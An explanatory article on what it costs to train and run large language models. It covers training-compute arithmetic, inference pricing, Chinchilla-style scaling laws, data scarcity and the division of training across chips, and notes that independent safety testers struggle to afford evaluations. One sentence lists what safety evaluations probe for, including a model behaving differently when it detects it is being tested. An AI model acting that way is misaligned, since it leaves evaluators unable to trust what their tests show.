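# The cost of scaling AI models, and who can afford to test them for safety

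## What is paid for when a model is trained and used

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to a request. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then runs it for customers. Both activities require expensive computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

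These costs also matter to governments and independent researchers. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, and they need computing power to run the models they test.

### Training a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Numbers called parameters, or weights, record the strength of these connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model makes a mistake, so that its later predictions improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters.

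A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of three quarters of a word per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. That many tokens of English prose would fill about 250 million novels of 100,000 words each, though not all of the training data was English prose.

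The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Developers run them on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One such chip, Nvidia's H800, can in theory perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second. The usual unit of purchase is the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

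No chip works at its theoretical peak for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation, often abbreviated MFU, is the useful model arithmetic a chip performs per second, divided by that peak. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on H800s. At those rates, a developer who pays for an hour on a chip gets the equivalent of 9 to 21 minutes of work at full speed.

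Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns general patterns of language and knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, running 50,000 chips for 60 days uses 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. A typical task is a maths problem with a checkable answer. Because the model must generate its attempts before they can be scored, reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at no more than about 20%.

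Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3%. The developer still has to store all the parameters, but each token takes far less computation than the model's size would suggest.

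### Running a model

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. Developers who sell access to their models through a programming interface generally charge by the token.

Reasoning models have made the number of tokens harder to guess, because they write out long intermediate work before they answer, and the user may never see it. OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output, so a short answer can cost more than its length implies. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that extended thinking multiplied the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, by 10 to 20.

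A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because it may need more tokens to finish a task. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, while another costs $5 per million and uses a million. The task costs $1 with the first model and $5 with the second. The cost per completed task is therefore usually a better basis for comparison than the price per token.

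An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and memory, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done or the budget runs out. Each call requires more inference. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on standard tasks, spent a little under $2 per run on average, calculated from the totals in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face. The article also describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations. The choice of scaffold can evidently affect the cost as much as the choice of model.

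A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves in dangerous ways. For example, it may test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network without assistance, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing such risks, and frameworks of this kind rely on evaluations for much of their evidence. In cost terms, most evaluations consist of inference. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, often through a scaffold, and scores the results.

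### Fixed costs and costs per use

Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once, however many people then use the model. Inference is a variable cost, which someone pays each time the model is used.

A small example shows how differently the two behave. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million and that customers use the resulting model for 10 billion tasks. The run adds one cent to the cost of each task. If a task also requires $5 of inference, its full cost is $5.01. Twice as many customers would bring the training share down to half a cent, but the $5 would remain $5. In total, meanwhile, inference dwarfs training: 10 billion tasks at $5 come to $50 billion, which is 500 times the cost of the run. Inference overtakes training as early as the 20 millionth task. (Five dollars would be a great deal for a chatbot's answer and very little for some agent tasks.)

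The example understates the developer's fixed cost, because it counts only the run that produces the finished model. Developers also pay for earlier experiments at smaller scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu compared estimated spending on final training runs with total research and development (R&D) spending on compute at three companies. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, but taken at face value they imply that a developer whose final run costs $100 million spends between $440 million and $1 billion on R&D compute in total. The training share of each task in the example would then be 4 to 10 cents, which is still small next to $5.

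A developer also has little time to spread a model's fixed cost before a newer model replaces it. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports to reconstruct OpenAI's finances over the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. It estimates that the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, which left $2 billion before salaries and marketing. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch, so on these figures GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost before its successor arrived. The comparison is rough, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because research cannot be cleanly assigned to a single model, and some of the work that went into GPT-5 will benefit later ones. Revenue from paying customers also went toward serving free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's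 inference spending in 2025 by the same estimates.

The $5 stays the same however many customers there are, but it could fall by next year. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI progress increasingly depends on heavier use of inference, which would make the cost per use a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that this cost cannot be spread across more users but disputes that it lasts, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI system first becomes able to do a complex piece of software work at a cost of $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline the article considers, the same work would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

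### Three meanings of "manageable"

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the cost of the newest and hardest work is separate from the cost of last year's work. A claim that AI costs are manageable or out of control can refer to either cost, or to the developer's total bill.

The total bill covers everything a developer spends in a given period, including research, training, inference and staff. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimates $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference against $4.5 billion of revenue, but calls these figures somewhat speculative because they come second-hand from press reports. On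 these estimates, Anthropic's compute spending alone exceeded its revenue by more than $2 billion. Whether a developer can afford such a bill depends on its sales and on how long investors will fund its losses.

The price of a fixed capability is what it costs, at a given date, to reach a set score on a set task with the cheapest model that can reach it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a closely related metric for a single agent, which is the smallest expenditure at which the agent reaches a score chosen by the tester. The metric has no finite value if the agent cannot reach the score at any expenditure, so it is not useful for tasks that are still out of reach. It suits a buyer who knows what work needs doing and wants it done cheaply. The price of a fixed capability is falling, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year on Epoch AI's estimate.

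The frontier task cost is the price of having the newest models do the hardest tasks they can. Ord (2025) estimated it in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* using a METR chart. The chart plots spending against the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Dividing the cost by the length gives an hourly rate. At their most economical settings, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work. Near the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At that rate, one attempt at a 1.5-hour task would cost around $525, with a 50% chance of failure. Ord treats this as moderate evidence that costs rise at the frontier. The chart covers few models, all of them now superseded, and he suspects that its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were too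 high.

A rising frontier task cost is not always bad news. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons for it. Models may be completing larger tasks, for which a human would also have charged more, or they may be using more compute relative to what a human would charge for the same task. If an agent spends $500 on an engineering task, that is far less than an engineer at $120 an hour would charge for a week of work, but more than the $180 they would charge for an hour and a half.

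The three quantities can move in opposite directions at the same time, and they have. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had dropped remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with costlier models. If the price of a task falls to a fifth of what it was and customers order 20 times as many, total spending on those tasks quadruples. And in the same year that the price of one task falls from $50,000 to $5,000, a new model may complete a harder one for the first time, at $100,000.

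A developer recovers its repeated inference costs, and in time perhaps its fixed training costs, from customers. A university group or non-profit organisation that tests the same model for safety pays for inference on every attempt and receives none of the revenue. These tests also tend to be expensive, because the models that most need testing are the newest ones and the relevant tasks are often the hardest. Using less compute would save money, but AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found that tests with modest compute limits can understate what a model is able to do. Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), reported that larger security tests are becoming prohibitively expensive and that researchers often share a single access point to a new model, where they soon reach the usage cap. Some testers do not pay the full price themselves. METR accepts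 no funding from AI companies but makes significant use of free tokens from them, which shifts part of the cost to the developers and leaves METR dependent on their willingness to keep covering it.

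## Estimating a training bill and choosing model size and data

Few public figures exist for the cost of individual training runs, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the cost with a few assumptions about the chips. The same arithmetic shows the choice every developer faces before a run, between spending a fixed budget on a larger model and spending it on more data.

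### From parameters and tokens to dollars

The estimate takes three steps:

- training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × hourly price

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the arithmetic operations in a language model. To process one token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training adds a second pass, which works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This pass takes about twice as many operations as the first, or four more per parameter. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

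Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens). If the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation, each chip-hour delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations. The run then takes 6.8 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips, and costs $17 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Halving utilisation to 20% doubles the chip-hours to 13.6 million and the cost to $34 million.

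The $17 million estimate is an illustration, not DeepSeek's actual bill. With the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for utilisation and price, the same run would cost between $12 million and $55 million. Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula instead of only the active ones would cause a much larger error, raising the estimate to more than $550 million.

The formula also leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small for short texts like theirs, which were 1,024 tokens long, but it grows with the length of the text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, training began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and ended with sequences of a million, although the model's attention design limits the extra computation.

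### What the estimate leaves out

The $17 million pays for one pretraining run in which nothing goes wrong. DeepSeek's engineers encountered loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Returning the model to an earlier saved state stopped the spikes only temporarily. They then changed how the model routes tokens to its experts. This change slows training by about 20% while it is active, but the software switches it on only after a spike, so *DeepSeek-V4* puts the overall delay at close to nothing. A developer that finds no such remedy may have to pay for weeks of computation twice.

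The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single final model to imitate them. The figure of 33 trillion tokens doesn't account for the computation used in either step.

Experiments and salaries add to the cost of the final run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, once experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning are included. For four models released between 2020 and 2023, it estimates that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. If these ratios held for the example with a $17 million final run, the whole project would cost between $29 million and $134 million. Denain and Wu's figures imply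 a higher multiple, 4 to 10, because they cover all of a company's research compute.

When a developer owns its chips, Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. At their rate of depreciation, a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year. If a chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, the hardware would lose about $8,300 in value in the first year, or 95 cents per hour, well below the $2.50 rental price. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as estimates based on ownership.

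Only companies that can buy the hardware get the saving. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 training run used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. A falling price per run therefore doesn't make training affordable for a small organisation that would have to buy a cluster to get that price.

### Dividing the budget between size and data

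For a fixed amount of compute, doubling a model's parameters halves the number of tokens it can train on. Researchers compare combinations of model size and data by the trained model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as size, data or compute increases. Returns diminish, with each doubling of the number of parameters lowering the loss by about 5% if nothing else limits the model. Because large models learned more from each token than small ones, they concluded that extra compute should go mostly into size, with the best number of parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model more than five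 times as large but use less than twice as much data.

The large models of the next two years were consistent with that advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

The advice changed with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated in three ways how best to split compute between model size and data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. As size increased, the loss fell and then rose, and the lowest point marked the best size for that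 budget. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The improvement did not require better chips, and the smaller model was cheaper to run.

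Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different result from Kaplan and colleagues partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model regardless of the amount of data, and a model measured halfway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, which matters because the trend bends slightly with scale.

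### The loss formula

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third is the penalty for limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

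Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants in their formula wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They found that the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added to the error. The corrected values, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give about 20 tokens per parameter.

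The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher, Chinchilla and three hypothetical models. All five are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
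| Best split of the example's budget | 307 billion | 5.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Same budget, split as for V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Cheapest model with the same loss as the row above | 174 billion | 3.1 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.116 |

Most of Gopher's penalty (first row) comes from a shortage of data. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly equal, and they add up to less than Gopher's.

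For a budget close to the example's, Hoffmann and colleagues projected 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, so the corrected formula moves the optimum only a little. Neither result is exact at this scale, because the projection extends far beyond the models it is based on and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare. The best ratio also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

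### Why developers go past the optimum

V4-Pro's training used about 670 tokens per active parameter, more than 30 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Developers commonly exceed that ratio on purpose. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. That goal leaves out the cost of running the model.

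Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. The last two rows of the table compare two models with the same predicted loss. The one with 49 billion parameters needs three times as much training compute, an extra 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but saves 250 billion operations on every token it processes. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 26 trillion tokens, or a year at 70 billion tokens a day. V4-Pro itself should do better than the table suggests, because it can also draw on its inactive experts.

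Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out this trade-off in general by looking for the model that reaches a given loss with the least combined training and inference compute. In one case, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects customers to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality would reduce total compute by 17%. In another, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data would reduce total compute by 28%. The developer has to forecast demand before training starts, and if the model attracts few users, the compute saved on inference will not offset the extra compute used in training.

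Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, and the smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters would predict. Calculations like the one above therefore overstate the benefit of long training, and the 26 trillion tokens are probably an underestimate.

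The case for small models is stronger when users can make several attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers users who sample several answers and succeed if at least one is right. For the price of one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model can give ten. If the large model is right half the time and the small one has a 10% chance on each attempt, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time. The advantage disappears if the small model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others, so Roberts and colleagues modelled how difficulty varies between questions. They still found that the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. However, all the models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and someone still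 has to pick out the correct answer from the samples.

Released models are moving in the same direction. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the size of published models with the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute. On his fitted line, the ratio of actual to optimal size is multiplied by 0.58 each year, so it halves about every 15 months. He wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, but the views in it are his own.

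The direction of this trend is more reliable than its speed. The post gives no error range for the fit, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla also counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, so a developer that switches from a dense model to one with many inactive experts appears to have shrunk its model even if its total parameter count has grown.

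Nobody knows how small a model can be and still match a larger one by training on more data. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the optimal size can never do so, however much data it is trained on. Ruiloba Portilla cites later work that did find a lower limit for rare and complex tasks, because common tasks take up a small model's capacity first.

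### The supply of text

Training small models for longer saves compute but uses more text. The best split of the example's budget uses 5.3 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro used 33 trillion.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public human-written text. It projected that the largest training sets would be about as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained past the Chinchilla optimum, as they now do.

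Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that text on the web grows by 3% each year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, a developer with four times the compute should train on twice the data. After five years at these rates, a developer would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

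### Filtering, generating and practising

Text varies in usefulness, so developers filter it. DeepSeek, for example, removes web pages of automatically generated or templated content. Filtering takes little compute. Suppose a developer uses a one-billion-parameter model to grade 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best third. Grading takes 2 × 10²³ operations, about 2% of the compute in the V4-Pro example. Discarding the other 67 trillion tokens is a greater loss when text is already scarce.

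Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. If the generating model has as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so synthetic text adds about a third to the compute for each token. If the developer keeps only one in ten generated answers, because the others are wrong or badly written, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. The dollar cost rises further because utilisation is lower during generation.

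Ruiloba Portilla connects this to the shrinking of models, because a small model that is cheap to run can also generate training data cheaply. He suggests that developers could use long reasoning by one model to produce better data for the next, which would raise capabilities without a larger pretraining run. He thinks the conditions for such a loop exist, but public data cannot show whether any developer has made it work.

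Reinforcement learning needs environments instead of text. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and a check that scores the result. If a model with 49 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them, the computation takes eight operations per parameter for each token. At 20% utilisation and $2.50 per chip-hour, a rough estimate of the cost is about $1.4 million. This excludes the cost of the machines that run the programs and websites an agent works with, and of the people who design the tasks and make sure that a model cannot pass the check without doing the work. These excluded costs depend more on the number and difficulty of the tasks than on the size of the model, so the training formula cannot be used to predict them.

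### Training on the same text again

A developer with spare compute and no new text can train on the old text again. Each complete pass is called an epoch and costs as much as the first. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as new data for the models they tested, but the benefit faded quickly after that. If demand for text doubles every year, four passes postpone the shortage by two years.

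Too many passes over the same text eventually make a model overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

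Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models helped even more than making one model larger. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best combination of methods matches what standard training would achieve with 5.17 times as much data. An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run, but they trained a single model to imitate one and kept 83% of the improvement. At the same rate of growth in demand, a fivefold saving in data would postpone the shortage by a little over two more years. That assumes the result holds for training sets more than 100,000 times as large as the 200 million tokens used in the experiments, which is a large extrapolation. No actual model reached the 5.17 figure either, because it is a limit calculated by extending the curves to infinitely many models of infinite size.

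Repeating training data works better when the text is good. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) describes work by Fang and colleagues showing that, at equal compute, repeated training on a filtered data set can beat training on the unfiltered set ten times its size. Removing text by filtering is therefore less of a loss than it first appears.

In Min's own experiments, training with small batches delayed overfitting when data was repeated, probably because the randomness in their updates makes memorising harder. A batch is the text a model processes before each update of its parameters. Large batches are convenient because many chips can work on one at the same time. But for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of text, the best batch was 64 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, compared with 512 or more in published training runs at a similar scale. The smaller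 batch raised the number of useful passes through the data from 8 to 20. Changes such as reshuffling the documents into new sequences for each pass raised it to 32.

The drawback of small batches is that training takes a long time, because they require many updates and each must finish before the next can begin. Extrapolating a very long way from small experiments, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Such long training times explain why a developer cannot simply buy more chips to make up for missing text. Larger batches become worthwhile again when there is a deadline, though even then a small batch on fewer chips sometimes reached a lower loss than a large batch on more chips. More chips can also shorten each update if the developer can divide the work of a single batch among them.

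## Dividing a training run across thousands of chips

No single chip has enough memory to train a large model, so developers have to divide the work of each batch across many chips. How they divide it affects how long the chips wait for data from one another, and therefore how many chip-hours the run takes.

### Why one chip is not enough

A standard training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter in a 16-bit number format. Another two hold its gradient, calculated in the backward pass, which shows how the error would change if the parameter changed slightly. The other 12 bytes are used by the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores three four-byte values for each parameter: a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of its gradient, and a running average of the gradient's square.

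At 16 bytes per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 26 terabytes, or the entire memory of 320 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This total includes the parameters that are inactive for a given token, because the next token may go to any expert.

The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the backward pass uses again. The more text a chip processes at once, the more memory its activations take up. Developers therefore often split a batch into micro-batches, process them one after another, and add up the gradients before updating the parameters.

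### Ways to divide the work

Large training runs usually combine several of these methods.

| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange, and when | What it saves | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, once per update | Time | The model fits on one chip |
| Sharded data parallelism (ZeRO, FSDP) | The batch and the stored model | Parameters before each calculation, gradients after the backward pass | Time and model memory | Each chip has enough text to work on during the transfers |
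| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Activations, in every layer | Model memory and calculation per layer | Layers are wide and links are very fast |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations, between neighbouring stages | Model memory | Links are slower and there are many micro-batches |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Tokens, to and from the experts in each layer that has them | Memory for experts | The model is a mixture of experts |
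| Context parallelism | Each text | Attention data, in every attention layer | Activation memory | Texts are very long |

### Copying or sharing the whole model

In data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that all copies receive the same update. Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* that each chip moves almost twice as much data as the gradients contain, however many chips take part.

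For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradients take up 16 gigabytes, and each chip moves about 32 gigabytes per update. The time this takes depends on the speed of the links between chips. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips with links of 900 gigabytes per second within groups of 72 chips and 100 gigabytes per second between groups. Moving the data would take 0.04 seconds at the faster speed and 0.3 seconds at the slower one. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, it would take more than four minutes.

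Data parallelism saves no memory. It also gives diminishing returns, because using more chips usually means using a larger batch, and beyond a certain batch size, adding more text improves each update less.

Sharded data parallelism, which developers call ZeRO or FSDP, removes the duplicate copies. Each chip stores a share of every layer. Just before computing a layer, each chip gets the parameters it is missing from the others, and it discards them afterwards. The chips repeat this exchange for the backward pass, and at the end each one receives the combined gradients for its own share. Across 1,024 chips, the 26 terabytes for V4-Pro come to 25 gigabytes per chip, plus working space.

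Full sharding increases the traffic between chips. An all-reduce first adds up the gradients, leaving each chip with a share of the result, and then distributes the shares to every chip. Full sharding performs the first operation once and the second twice, so it moves 1.5 times as much data as an all-reduce. It also repeats the transfers for every micro-batch.

Developers can avoid the extra traffic by splitting only the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter across chips. The 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes in full, but if 64 chips split the optimiser's data, each needs about 34 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip. This would not be enough for V4-Pro, because each chip would still have to hold the other four bytes per parameter, which come to more than 6 terabytes.

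Full sharding does not have to slow the run down, because software can fetch parameters while the chip is working on an earlier calculation. Suppose a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. It uses each parameter for about 16,000 operations in a forward pass, which take 16 picoseconds. Fetching a one-byte parameter takes about 1 picosecond over the faster GB300 links and about 10 over the slower ones, so the transfer can finish in time. With only 1,024 tokens, the calculation would take 2 picoseconds, and the chip would have to wait for the slower links.

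### Splitting the layers

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of the matrices in every layer. All the chips in a group work on the same tokens, then combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. Software cannot easily run this exchange alongside other calculations, because it depends on results the chips have just produced. Developers therefore confine tensor parallelism to chips with the fastest links between them. Chips also multiply the slices less efficiently if they are too small.

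Fan and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of chips in a tensor-parallel group when the chips also shard their parameters:

t = √(1.2 × (h / s) × (Bₜ / B꜀))

Here h is the inner width of the layer, s is the number of tokens per chip, Bₜ is the speed of the links within the group, and B꜀ is the speed of the links that carry parameters. For a conventional layer with an inner width of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens per chip, the result is 6.6 if the links within the group are nine times as fast as the others, so a developer might use groups of four or eight. The experts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro have an inner width of only 3,072, which lowers the result to 2. If all their traffic uses equally fast links, the result falls below 1, and tensor parallelism is not worth using. The formula ignores transfers that take place during calculation. Parameter transfers are easier to run at that time, so the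 formula tends to favour tensor parallelism too much.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each chip, or group of chips, holds several consecutive layers and passes its activations on to the next stage. This requires little communication, but the later stages have nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches them, and the pipeline empties gradually at the end. If there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes one turn per micro-batch, every stage works for m turns while the whole process takes m + p − 1. The idle fraction is therefore

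(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, each chip is idle for 15 of 79 turns, or 19% of the time. Using 256 micro-batches cuts idle time to 5.5%, but requires either a larger batch or smaller micro-batches, which chips process less efficiently.

Newer schedules reduce the idle time in other ways. Interleaving gives each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model, which shortens the pipeline's start and end but requires more transfers. Amer and colleagues describe Zero Bubble, a schedule that splits the backward pass in two. Each chip first calculates what the previous stage is waiting for, then calculates the gradients for its own parameters later, in turns when it would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's DualPipe extends this idea by sending micro-batches through the pipeline in both directions.

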